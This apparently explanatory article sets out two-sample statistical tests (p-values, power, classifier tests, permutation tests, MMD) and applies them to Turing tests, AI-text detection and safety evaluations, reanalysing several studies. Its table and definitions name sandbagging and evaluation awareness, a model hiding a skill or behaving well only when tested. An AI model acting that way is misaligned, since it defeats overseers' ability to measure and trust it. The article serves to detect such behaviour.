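# Two-sample statistical tests for judging the human-likeness of AI systems and the soundness of safety evaluations

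## Background: comparing two sets of samples

In the imitation game, now usually known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Statistically, it is a two-sample test, a procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source. Several current questions about AI have this form: whether people can tell a chatbot's conversation from a person's, whether an AI model wrote a given text, whether a model's weak score on a test reflects its real ability, and whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use.

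### Turing's game

The first version of Turing's game is played by three people. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another, and they communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator knows the man and woman only as X and Y and must say at the end which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

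The original test compares the judge's error rate in games with a man to the error rate in games with a machine, so the man's success at deceiving the judge sets the standard. In the usual modern version, the judge has to say which of two players is a person and which is a machine, and the standard is guessing. In 1976, James Moor framed the question as whether the judge's chance of picking out the machine is "significantly greater than 50 percent" (quoted in Kabbach, 2025, *Normality and the Turing Test*).

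A single game is not conclusive under either version, because the judge would have to name one player as the machine even if both were human. Turing therefore imagined many interrogators and a count of how often they were right. In a 1952 broadcast, which Kabbach also quotes, he added that a jury should judge many times and should sometimes face a real man, because otherwise its members could answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. The trials with real people supply the second sample. Recognising every machine doesn't show that a jury has skill unless it is also known how often the jury mistakes people for machines.

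### The vocabulary of testing

A *distribution* describes which outcomes a source can produce and how often it produces each. For example, a commuter's wait for the bus may usually be three to eight minutes and occasionally twenty. She sees only a *sample* of these waits, such as those on ten mornings, and infers the distribution from it.

A chatbot's distribution over replies depends on what the other party types. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) gives a strict definition of imitation that accounts for this: for any mix of contexts, the imitator's output must lie within a small total variation distance of the original's. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A real test covers only the conversations that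 somebody held, and according to the paper, nobody has a good way to test the requirement for every mix of contexts, since there can be infinitely many contexts.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test. In a two-sample test, it is usually that both samples come from the same distribution. The statistician Ronald Fisher illustrated the idea in 1935 with a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick out the four where the milk went in first. The null hypothesis is that she cannot taste any difference. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight and only one is right, so a guesser has a 1.4% chance of a perfect score.

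That 1.4% is the *p-value* of a perfect score. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Three right cups out of four would be far weaker evidence. Of the 70 possible selections, 16 contain exactly three right cups and one contains all four, so a guesser has a 17 in 70 chance of doing at least that well, and the p-value is 24%.

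People often misread p-values. The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), stresses that a p-value does not measure the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so the 1.4% is not the chance that the woman is guessing. The figure also depends on every other assumption about the experiment, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out. If the milk-first cups were cooler, or if she glimpsed the pouring, the p-value could be tiny even if she couldn't taste the difference.

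The *significance level* is a cut-off that the tester chooses in advance. If the p-value falls below it, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. At the usual level of 5%, a perfect score in the tea test counts as a detection, but three out of four does not. The level also caps the risk of a false alarm, so people who cannot taste the difference would pass at most 5% of the time.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and we test at the 5% level whether it favours heads. With ten tosses, the test would detect the bias only about one time in twenty. With a hundred tosses, it would do so about six times in ten, and with a thousand, almost always.

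*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in four steps: choose a significance level, reduce the two samples to a single number (the test statistic), compute its p-value, and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the significance level. For bus waits on two routes, the statistic might be the difference between the average waits. Conversations have no obvious average. In the imitation game, a judge tries to tell the two samples apart, and the statistic is the share of correct identifications. A classifier two-sample test replaces the judge with a program that learns to tell the samples apart.

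Turing's own forecast looks lenient by this standard. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. A judge who guessed at random would get 70 or more of 100 games right only about four times in 100,000, so a machine that only just met the forecast would still differ detectably from a person. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the judge does no better than guessing, the machine's output may match human output so closely that no observer could tell them apart, or the judge may have missed a real difference.

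The remaining terms describe detectors that flag individual cases. A smoke alarm's *true positive rate* is the share of fires for which it sounds. Its *false positive rate* is the share of evenings without a fire on which it sounds. Both rates are needed to judge an alarm, because one that sounds constantly would catch every fire but also sound on every evening without one. An AI-text detector produces a false positive when it flags a human's writing as AI-generated, and a test for whether a model is hiding its ability produces one when it flags an honest model.

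Many detectors produce a score and leave the user to choose the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) summarizes a detector's performance across all cut-offs in one number. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *How to Make Sense of Reliability?* (Metsämuuronen and Niemensivu, 2025) repeats a well-known illustration of this probability, under another name, in which the man is taller than the woman on 92 of 100 random blind dates between young adults. Height therefore has an AUROC of 0.92 as a detector of men.

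Even with an AUROC of 0.92, a test can miss many true cases when false alarms must be rare. If the heights of men and women follow bell curves of equal width and height separates the two groups with that AUROC, a cut-off that mistakes 5% of the women for men correctly identifies about 63% of the men. Using a stricter cut-off that mistakes only 1% of the women reduces this to about 37%.

### Which samples each question compares

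*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, for instance to hide a dangerous skill. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated and not in real use (*deployment*). The evidence on evaluation awareness consists of *transcripts*, which are records of interactions with a model, including its messages and its calls to software tools.

| Question | One sample | The other sample | What a difference would suggest |
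|---|---|---|---|
| Does the machine converse like a person? | Conversations with the machine | Conversations with people | The machine does not pass for human |
| Did a model write this? | The suspect text or corpus | Human writing of the same kind | A model wrote some or all of it |
| Is a weak test score honest? | The model's test answers | Honest answers at the same level of ability | The model may be sandbagging |
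| Can a model recognise an evaluation? | Evaluation transcripts | Deployment transcripts | A model could behave well only when tested |

Human writing is plentiful as a comparison sample, but Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, observes that it has no single distribution, because a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on the fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language are different sources. A detector's error rates therefore apply only to the kinds of writers it was tested on. Honest answers at the same level are harder to obtain. The tester doesn't have the suspect model's own honest answers, so they have to use a stand-in for them.

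Tests also differ in how freely the tester can gather more evidence. Turing's interrogator can follow up a strange answer or return to an earlier one, and can therefore choose questions on which a person and a machine are likely to differ. Someone who runs a detector on a finished essay has only its text. Schnell compares judging from the text alone to reconstructing a history from its traces, and suggests that an instructor who doubts an essay may learn more by questioning the student about it.

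### One item or two populations

Comparing two sets of essays tests whether the populations they came from differ. The same data can answer that question almost beyond doubt and still provide little evidence about whether a machine wrote a particular essay.

Suppose that machine-written essays have longer sentences than human ones, on average, by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much essays of one kind vary). With 25 essays in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With 1,000 in each, it would do so less than once in 100,000 times, and the tester could be confident that the two kinds of essay differ. But classifying individual essays by sentence length, even with the best possible cut-off, would be right only about 54% of the time, because larger samples make the estimated averages more precise without reducing the overlap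 between the two kinds of essay.

Medical researchers often face this problem when they find a difference between patients and healthy people and hope to use it to diagnose individuals. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* explains that adding subjects to a brain-scan study can make even a very small group difference significant without changing the overlap between the groups. When the group means differ by a full standard deviation, the best cut-off still puts about 31 people in 100 into the wrong group. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* warns against treating even a difference of that size as a diagnostic sign.

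A comparison of groups estimates the probability of a feature given the group, but judging a single case requires the probability of the group given the feature. That probability depends on *prevalence*, the share of the examined cases that belong to the group. Schnell gives the example of an imaginary detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-generated. If half of the 10,000 essays are AI-generated, the same detector flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, so 95% of the flagged essays are AI-generated.

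Even a sound judgment about a text does not establish what its author did. Schnell separates four claims: that a passage resembles machine writing, that a machine probably produced it, that a particular student used a machine, and that the student broke the rules. Each claim needs evidence beyond that for the one before it. For example, a student who used a machine may have used only a grammar tool that the rules allow.

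For some purposes, only the population matters. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) describes a way to estimate what share of a collection of peer reviews a language model wrote or substantially changed, without classifying any single review. The researchers generate a set of machine-written reviews by giving a model the same instructions that human reviewers received. They measure how often words occur in the human and machine reviews, then find the mixture of the two that best fits the collection. They check the method on artificial collections whose machine-written share they already know. Similar reasoning applies to height. If men in a town average 178 cm and women 165 cm, a large crowd of residents with an average of 171.5 cm is probably about half men, though the average doesn't show which residents are men.

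Evidence about one item can be just as uninformative about the population. If a student forgets to delete a chatbot's offer of further help from an essay, a reader can tell that a chatbot wrote it, but humans may have written all the other essays in the pile.

What counts as one observation depends on what is being tested. An essay is a single observation, and its length limits how much evidence it can provide. A model suspected of sandbagging is also a single case, but it can answer thousands of questions, and each answer is another observation. The tester can therefore assess one model by comparing two large samples, provided someone can say what honest answers would look like.

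## How a classifier two-sample test works

A classifier two-sample test replaces the judge with a trained program and measures how often the program correctly identifies which sample an unseen item came from. If both samples come from the same distribution, no program can do better than guessing, so an accuracy clearly above one half is evidence that the distributions differ.

Friedman described an early version of the test in *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing*, presented at a physics conference in 2003. Statisticians already had good tests for comparing two sets of single numbers, such as waiting times for a bus. These tests lose power when each observation has many measurements, because even a large sample covers the possible combinations only thinly. Friedman proposed training a classifier to score every item by how much it resembles the first sample. Any ordinary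 test can then compare the two sets of scores. Lopez-Paz and Oquab gave the method its usual modern form, in which the statistic is the classifier's accuracy on items held out from training.

### The procedure step by step

1. Pool the two samples and label each item with its source, for example 0 for human and 1 for machine.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
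3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Let the classifier predict the label of every held-out item, and record the share it gets right.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would produce, and compute the p-value.

The held-out part is necessary because a flexible classifier can memorise its training data. It could label every training item correctly even if the labels were random.

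Suppose the held-out part contains n items, half from each source. Under the null hypothesis, an item's content carries no information about its label, so each prediction has a 1/2 probability of being right. For large n, the accuracy approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n).

For example, a classifier might get 55% of the held-out items right. With 400 items, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard deviations above chance, and a guesser would do at least that well only about 2.6% of the time. With 100 items, the standard deviation is 5 points, so 55% is only one standard deviation above chance, and a guesser would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

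*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) applies this design to social media replies. The researchers combined equal numbers of replies written by humans and by language models, trained a classifier based on the language model BERT, and measured its accuracy on held-out replies, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in training, but a reply classified in all three runs still counts as one observation in the formula.

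Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the power of the test. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power at the 5% level is approximately

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. For a true accuracy of 55%, this gives a power of 26% with 100 held-out items, 64% with 400 and 94% with 1,000. Halving the classifier's advantage over guessing roughly quadruples the number of items needed. A tester who wants 90% power needs about 210 items if the true accuracy is 60%, about 850 if it is 55%, and more than 21,000 if it is 51%.

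The tester has to divide limited data between training and testing. More training data usually makes the classifier better, but leaves fewer items to test it on. A simple classifier needs less training data but may miss complicated patterns. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) uses half the data for each and describes this as a sensible default when nothing is known in advance.

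Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on papers from a machine learning conference, with a small neural network as the classifier and a significance level of 1%. The held-out sets contained 138 to 394 papers. When the two samples covered different topics, such as neuroscience and Bayesian inference, the test detected the difference in nearly all of 500 trials. When both samples were papers on Bayesian inference, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials.

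The trained classifier can also help explain a difference. The tester can read the items it classified most confidently, or check which features it relied on. In the experiment with conference papers, the features that pointed to statistical learning theory included the word stems "inequ", "tight" and "norm".

### Permutation tests

The normal approximation requires a classifier that has never seen the held-out items. With little data, testers often prefer *cross-validation*, in which they divide the data into several parts and hold out each part in turn. Every item then contributes to the measured accuracy. But the classifiers share most of their training data, and each item helps train the classifiers tested on the other parts, so the results are no longer independent.

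A permutation test solves this by measuring the accuracy that chance alone produces. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016) describe the steps in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*. The tester computes the accuracy with the real labels, then shuffles the labels among the items, repeats the whole procedure and records the new accuracy. The tester does this several hundred times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled runs that did at least as well as the real one. If both samples come from the same distribution, the real labelling is one of many equally likely ones, so its accuracy should usually be similar to that of the shuffled runs.

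Fisher's tea test in the previous section works the same way, comparing the woman's answer with all 70 ways of choosing four cups from eight. With hundreds of essays there are too many labellings to list, so the tester draws some at random.

The tester must retrain the classifier each time the labels are shuffled. If the tester trained it once and shuffled the labels only afterwards, overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data) would raise accuracy in the real run but not in the shuffled runs. Retraining gives every run the same advantage, so the test stays valid even if the tester measures accuracy on the training data. However, Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that with very many measurements per item, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy on its training data under the real labels and under every shuffled version. The real accuracy then never exceeds the shuffled accuracies,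 and the test's power falls towards zero.

Permutation tests add computing time, since 300 shuffles require 300 more rounds of training. The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. If the tester counts the real labelling as one of the runs, as is usual, 99 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1%.

### Items that are not independent

The variance formula 1/(4n) applies when the results for different held-out items are independent. Suppose the 400 items in the example are 20 texts by each of 20 authors. If the classifier misjudges one text by an author, it will probably misjudge others by the same author. If the correlation between the results for two texts by one author is 0.2, the variance of the accuracy is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what the formula gives, and the 400 texts provide about as much evidence as 83 independent ones. The standard deviation rises from 2.5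 to about 5.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% is less than one standard deviation above chance.

A worse problem arises when texts by one author appear in both the training part and the held-out part. The classifier may learn that one member of the first group overuses semicolons, and then correctly assign that person's held-out essays to that group. It could therefore do better than guessing even when the two groups write alike on average.

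The remedy is to keep related items together. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026), which tests whether classifiers can separate people's writing from AI imitations of it, places each author in either the training part or the test part. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines how language models tell AI text from human text, groups all texts derived from the same human original so that a classifier cannot gain by recognising a topic. The researchers keep the same groups when they estimate uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the data at random, with replacement. In a permutation test, if each author belongs entirely to one sample, the tester should likewise shuffle labels among authors rather than single texts.

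A thousand texts from one model can support a claim about that model, but they count as only one observation of language models in general. To support the broader claim, the tester has to try the classifier on models whose text was not in its training data. *Beating the Style Detector* includes such a check. A classifier trained on text from one of Anthropic's Opus models reached an AUROC of 0.913 on text from one of OpenAI's GPT models, and a classifier trained on the GPT model's text reached 0.888 on the Opus model's.

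The two samples may also differ in something the tester does not care about, such as length. The tester must then ask whether human and machine essays of the same length differ. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) proves that this is much harder to test when the unwanted factor varies continuously. If a test keeps its false positive rate at 5% for every possible pair of continuous distributions, its power cannot exceed 5% against any difference.

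No two items then share exactly the same value of the factor, so the tester has to compare items with nearby values and assume that nothing important changes in between. One method that Lee and colleagues propose weights the items differently. If a certain length is twice as common among the human essays as among the machine essays, each machine essay of that length counts double. It is simpler to collect matched samples in the first place, for instance by having the model write on the same topics and at the same length as the people.

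### From accuracy to total variation distance

If the two sources are equally common, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

The proof is short. Call the sources P and Q, and let A be the set of items that a classifier assigns to P. It is right about items from P with probability P(A) and about items from Q with probability 1 − Q(A). Its accuracy is the average of the two:

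accuracy = 1/2 + (P(A) − Q(A))/2.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest value that P(A) − Q(A) can take over all sets of items A, so no classifier can have accuracy above (1 + TV)/2. A classifier reaches this limit if it assigns each item to the source that produces it more often.

Suppose people's replies in a chat are short 50% of the time, medium 30% and long 20%, while a machine's are short 20%, medium 30% and long 50%. The best rule attributes short replies to people and long ones to the machine, and can assign medium ones to either. TV is 0.3, the difference between the two sources' shares of short replies. The rule is right 65% of the time.

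Testers do not know the best rule, but they can use any classifier to get a lower bound on TV. Rearranging the formula shows that TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1, so a true accuracy of 55% implies a TV of at least 0.1. Measured accuracy also varies by chance. If a classifier scores 55% on 400 items, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true accuracy exceeds about 50.9%, which lowers the bound on TV to just under 0.02.

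A weak classifier gives only a lower bound on the difference between two samples, because it may miss whatever separates them. Even if its accuracy is near 50%, a stronger classifier may still find a difference. Hediger and colleagues construct an example with five measurements per item. Each measurement has the same distribution in both samples, but the last two are strongly correlated in one sample and unrelated in the other. A classifier that used only one measurement would do no better than guessing. Their random forest, which combines many decision trees and can use several measurements together, detected the difference with 300 items per sample and a p-value just under 1%.

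No classifier is best for every kind of difference. According to Friedman, methods that compare whole items with their nearest neighbours have high power when the samples differ in many measurements, while decision trees are more sensitive when the samples differ in only a few.

The formula needs an adjustment when one source is more common than the other. If people write 90% of the replies in the chat example, even a long reply has only a 22% chance of being the machine's. A classifier that maximizes accuracy will therefore label every reply human, and will be 90% accurate without distinguishing the two sources. To solve this, Hediger and colleagues average the accuracy on the two sources, so that both count equally. They also move the cut-off, so that the classifier attributes a reply to the machine whenever the probability that the machine wrote it exceeds the machine's overall share of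 replies, here 10%. Long replies are then attributed to the machine again, and the average accuracy returns to 65%.

### Judging items in pairs

In Turing's game, the judge sees two players and knows that exactly one is a machine. Suppose the judge scores each player on how human they seem, without regard to the other player, and names the higher scorer as the person. The judge's pairwise accuracy is then the probability that a randomly chosen person scores higher than a randomly chosen machine, which is the definition of AUROC. If the judge breaks ties by tossing a coin, a tie counts as half a success in both measures.

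For instance, suppose three human texts score 9, 6 and 4 and three machine texts score 7, 3 and 2. The first human text outscores all three machine texts, and each of the other two outscores two of them. The judge would be right in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The Mann-Whitney test, one of the standard tests Friedman suggested for comparing the scores, uses this same count.

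This puts several kinds of experiment on one scale. In a three-player Turing test, the machine's pass rate is the share of games in which the judge mistakes it for the person, which is one minus the judge's accuracy. In a realism comparison, the judge sees one transcript from a safety evaluation and one from deployment and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the evaluation. A rate of 40% on either measure means that the judge picked the person or the deployment transcript 60% of the time, and 50% means that the judge did no better than guessing.

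Accuracy on pairs has to be converted to accuracy on single items before it can be used in the lower bound on TV from the last subsection, because pairs make the judge's task easier. In the blind dates example from the previous section, the man is taller in 92% of couples, but someone guessing the sex of one person at a time from height alone would be right only about 84% of the time, assuming bell curves of equal width. Using 84% in the formula gives a TV of 0.68 for height, whereas using 92% would wrongly give 0.84.

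The equality also requires the judge to score each transcript separately. A judge who compares two transcripts side by side may notice contrasts that neither would reveal alone, and may even judge A more human than B, B more human than C, and C more human than A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Matching pairs by topic can also break the equality. If a judge finds cooking texts more human than legal ones regardless of who wrote them, topic will add noise to comparisons of random pairs but cancel out in pairs on the same topic, so accuracy on matched pairs may be higher than the AUROC across the whole collection.

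Counting pairs can also make a sample look larger than it is. Twenty human and twenty machine texts form 400 possible pairs, but each text appears in 20 of them. If the two sources do not differ, the standard deviation of the AUROC is about 9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 400 independent pairs. An AUROC of 55% is therefore about half a standard deviation above chance.

### Other tests and their power

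Accuracy is easy to understand but discards information, because a correct prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99% confidence. Accuracy also changes in steps, which matters in small samples. With 20 held-out items, a classifier that guesses at random gets 14 or more right 5.8% of the time and 15 or more right 2.1% of the time. A test at the 5% level must therefore require at least 15 correct answers, which makes it stricter than intended and reduces its power.

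Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, calculated the loss for a simple case, in which both samples follow normal distributions of the same shape and may differ only in their averages. They found that testing through a linear classifier's accuracy is nearly as good as the best possible test, because the sample sizes the two tests require grow at the same rate as the number of measurements increases. Gerber (2025) also proves, in an MIT thesis, that tests of classifier accuracy are near-optimal.

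A constant factor can still matter when data are scarce. Rosenblatt and colleagues deduced from the results of Ramdas and colleagues that the accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as Hotelling's test, a classical comparison of averages. That figure may be too high, because setting the two power formulas of Ramdas and colleagues equal gives a factor of about 2.5 for faint differences spread over many measurements. The simulations of Rosenblatt and colleagues are firmer evidence of a loss. With 40 observations of 23 measurements each, tests that compared averages detected moderate differences more often than the accuracy tests did. However, the simulated samples differed only in their averages, which favours tests of averages. For essays or conversations, nobody knows in advance which average to compare.

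**Classification probabilities.** A test can use the probability that most classifiers produce for each item before choosing a label. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) converts each probability p into log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and averages these over one of the samples. An item with a probability of 0.99 contributes 4.6, while one with a probability of 0.6 contributes only 0.4. The paper shows that with the true probabilities, this average equals the average log likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each item is under the two distributions. By a classical theorem, no test has more power than one that uses the likelihood ratio.

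In practice, the classifier has to estimate the probabilities. Cai and colleagues prove that their test approaches maximum power if the estimates become accurate for every possible item, a condition they call somewhat strong and artificial. In their simulation, which compared samples of 100 items from distributions with different averages, each probability test had more power than the accuracy test using the same classifier. The method uses a permutation test, so the classifier has to run again for every shuffle.

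**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** is a test that needs no classifier. The tester chooses a *kernel*, a formula that measures how similar two items are. MMD compares the average similarity of items within each sample with the average similarity of items from different samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, these averages should be about equal. MMD can use all the data for the comparison, but its power depends on the kernel, and its value is harder to interpret than a classifier's share of correct guesses.

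MMD also has to compare every item with every other, so doubling the data quadruples the work (Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero, 2022, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*). A sample of 10,000 items contains about 50 million pairs. Faster versions use fewer pairs but have less statistical power. On the conference papers, full MMD detected differences between topics in 88% to 100% of trials, and a fast version did so in 24% to 97%. Hediger and colleagues find that MMD tends to do better than their random forest when the samples differ mainly in how the measurements depend on each other, and that the forest does well when single measurements differ, even if only a few do.

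All the tests so far require the tester to fix the number of items in advance. A tester who looks at the results after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, will raise a false alarm about 13% of the time. Sequential tests allow such checks. In one approach, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fixed share of the current total on the classifier's guess about each new item, at even odds. If the two distributions are identical and each source is equally likely to supply the next item, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and report a difference at the 5% level whenever the total reaches 20 units. The classifier can also keep learning from the items it has already judged.

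This freedom reduces the test's power at any given sample size. If the true accuracy is 55% and the tester stakes 10% of the current money on each item, the money reaches 20 units within 400 items a little over 40% of the time, whereas the fixed test detects the difference 64% of the time. But the tester can continue past 400 items, and needs about 600 on average to reach 20 units. With a true accuracy of 70% and a stake of 40%, the average is about 40 items.

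The two samples can be very unequal in size when one kind of item is rare. For example, jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, are a tiny fraction of what users type. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (Zhou and Yu, 2026) simulated the ordinary test with 100 items in one sample and up to 19,900 in the other. At the most extreme ratio, the test gave no false positives in 1,000 trials, although the intended rate was 5%. The classifier had learned to favour the larger sample, and the test also lost power to detect real differences. Adding items to the larger sample could make the test worse.

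To handle unequal samples, Zhou and Yu split the training part of the larger sample into blocks about as big as the training part of the smaller one. They train a separate classifier on each block together with the small sample's training part, test all the classifiers on the same held-out items, and combine the p-values by a rule that allows for their dependence. They then swap the training and held-out halves and repeat. When the samples were very unequal, this method had far more power than the ordinary test, and its power often grew with the larger sample. At the most extreme ratio, its false positive rate was 6.5% to 7.4%, above the intended 5%, while MMD's stayed between 4.6% and 5.1%.

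## What "different" and "no difference found" each establish

When a two-sample test rejects the null hypothesis, the tester learns that the two distributions differ, but not how much or in what way. A failure to reject is less informative, because the distributions may be identical, the judge may have looked at the wrong features, or the sample may have been too small.

Equality depends only on the two distributions, but indistinguishability also depends on who is trying to tell them apart. The bias of the coin in the first section was almost undetectable in ten tosses but easy to detect in a thousand, and someone who could only hear the coin land would never detect it. A claim that two sources are indistinguishable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the judge, the features the judge can observe and the number of observations.

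Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023), in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, turn this into a definition. They fix a context, which includes the human distribution, the share of items that are machine-made, the cost of each kind of error, any processing of the items before judging, and the set of classifiers allowed. A machine is τ-undetectable in that context if

1 − R(best allowed classifier) / R(guessing) ≤ τ,

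where R is the expected cost of errors. If both sources are equally common and both errors cost the same, the left side equals 2 × accuracy − 1, which is also the lower bound on total variation distance from the previous section. The result also depends on which human distribution the tester chooses. A machine could produce pictures that pass for the work of impressionists in general but not for Monet's.

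### The game-theory study

Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested whether people could tell game-theory problems written by professors from problems written by GPT-5. They collected about 150 problems from undergraduate courses at five American universities. They gave GPT-5 either a short prompt, like one an instructor might use, or a long prompt that warned it an expert would try to identify its work. They then selected 90 of the course problems and 90 from each prompt.

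To keep evaluators from relying on writing style, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro rewrite every problem. Gemini reduced each one to a short summary of its game-theoretic content, then wrote a new word problem from the summary. The original solution still had to be correct for the new problem. Gemini also wrote all the solutions, including those to the professors' problems.

The 67 evaluators were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory. Each classified 40 problems and earned 50 cents per correct answer. Some saw only the problems, while others also saw the solutions. Their mean accuracy was 50.9%. The best evaluator got 70% right and the worst 30%, which is about the range to expect from 67 people guessing.

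An individual evaluator had little chance of showing any skill. To do better than guessing at the 5% level, an evaluator had to get at least 26 of 40 answers right, and someone with a true accuracy of 52% would do so only about 7% of the time. A test on the pooled sample of 2,680 classifications would detect the same accuracy about two-thirds of the time.

For the pooled data, Golub and colleagues used a randomisation test, a form of the permutation test described in the previous section. They kept the evaluators' answers fixed, randomly assigned the labels "human" and "machine" to the problems 10,000 times, and each time recomputed the share of answers that matched. They did not need to retrain anything, because the evaluators had never seen the true labels. Shuffling the labels of whole problems also accounts for several people having judged the same problem. The random labellings had an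 average accuracy of 48.8%, and only 1.4% did at least as well as the true labels (p = 0.014). The researchers concluded that the evaluators could collectively detect a difference that no individual could.

That p-value is probably too small. If a random label is equally likely to be "human" or "machine", the average should be 50%. Shuffling labels across all 450 items in the experiment, where a problem with its solution and the same problem without it count as two items, gives an average of 48.8%. Of these items, 180 were human and 270 were machine-made, so 60% of the random labels were "machine", while the evaluators answered "human" 56% of the time. But about half the problems each evaluator saw were human, so an evaluator with no skill would average 50%. Compared with 50%, the observed 50.9% is less than one standard deviation above chance, and the p-value is about 0.18.

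The separate conditions also give only weak evidence that people could tell the problems apart. None of the three groups of evaluators beat chance significantly (p = 0.105, 0.488 and 0.404). Evaluators who saw solutions did better when they reported medium or high confidence, reaching 53.4% accuracy. Golub and colleagues report p = 0.0006 for this result, but testing against a chance level of 50% gives about 0.02, and they examined several subgroups. Confident answers from evaluators who didn't see solutions were right exactly half the time.

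A classifier gives much stronger evidence of a difference. The researchers trained a logistic regression on nine measurable features, such as the number of words, equations and sub-questions, and tested it by cross-validation. It identified the source of 70.0% of problems when GPT-5 had the long prompt and 66.7% when it had the short one. With 180 problems in each comparison, both results are more than four standard deviations above chance. The two distributions therefore differ, although 67 people who knew the subject could barely tell them apart, if at all.

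The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Solutions to the professors' problems were on average 2.27 times as long as the problems, compared with 1.96 times for problems from the short prompt and 1.66 for those from the long one. Golub and colleagues infer that professors write problems that require more reasoning per word of setup. But the normaliser may have contributed to this difference. The long prompt asked for 100 to 150 words, and the rewritten problems averaged 188, so either GPT-5 exceeded the limit or the normaliser added words. They also caution that the classifier learned GPT-5's habits under two particular prompts, and that a user could probably filter those habits out.

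### The Finnish Turing test

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to do worse than in English, because it would have learned from less Finnish text and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Each of the 36 participants sent written questions to another participant and to the model, saw both answers side by side, and finally judged which respondent was human. The researchers decided in advance that the model would pass if the final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance.

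The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, and the researchers reported a pass. Their criterion for passing treats a failure to detect a difference as evidence that there is none. With 33 decided games, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 22 correct verdicts, or about 67%, to show that the judges did better than chance. If the judges' true accuracy had been 60%, the experiment would have detected the difference from chance only a little over a quarter of the time. At 70%, it would still have missed it more than a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about one third to just over two thirds.

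Under a pass criterion of this kind, the fewer games an experiment has, the easier it is for a machine to pass. But small samples can still reveal large differences. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) describes an earlier study in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. Someone guessing at random would do that well only about 1% of the time.

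The Finnish judges' explanations suggest that the answers did differ. In 23 rounds of questioning, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. The opposite rule would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided rounds. Accuracy far below 50% is as much evidence of a difference as accuracy far above it, because the judge has found an informative feature but is drawing the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers identified this cue only after the games, so a new sample would have to confirm it.

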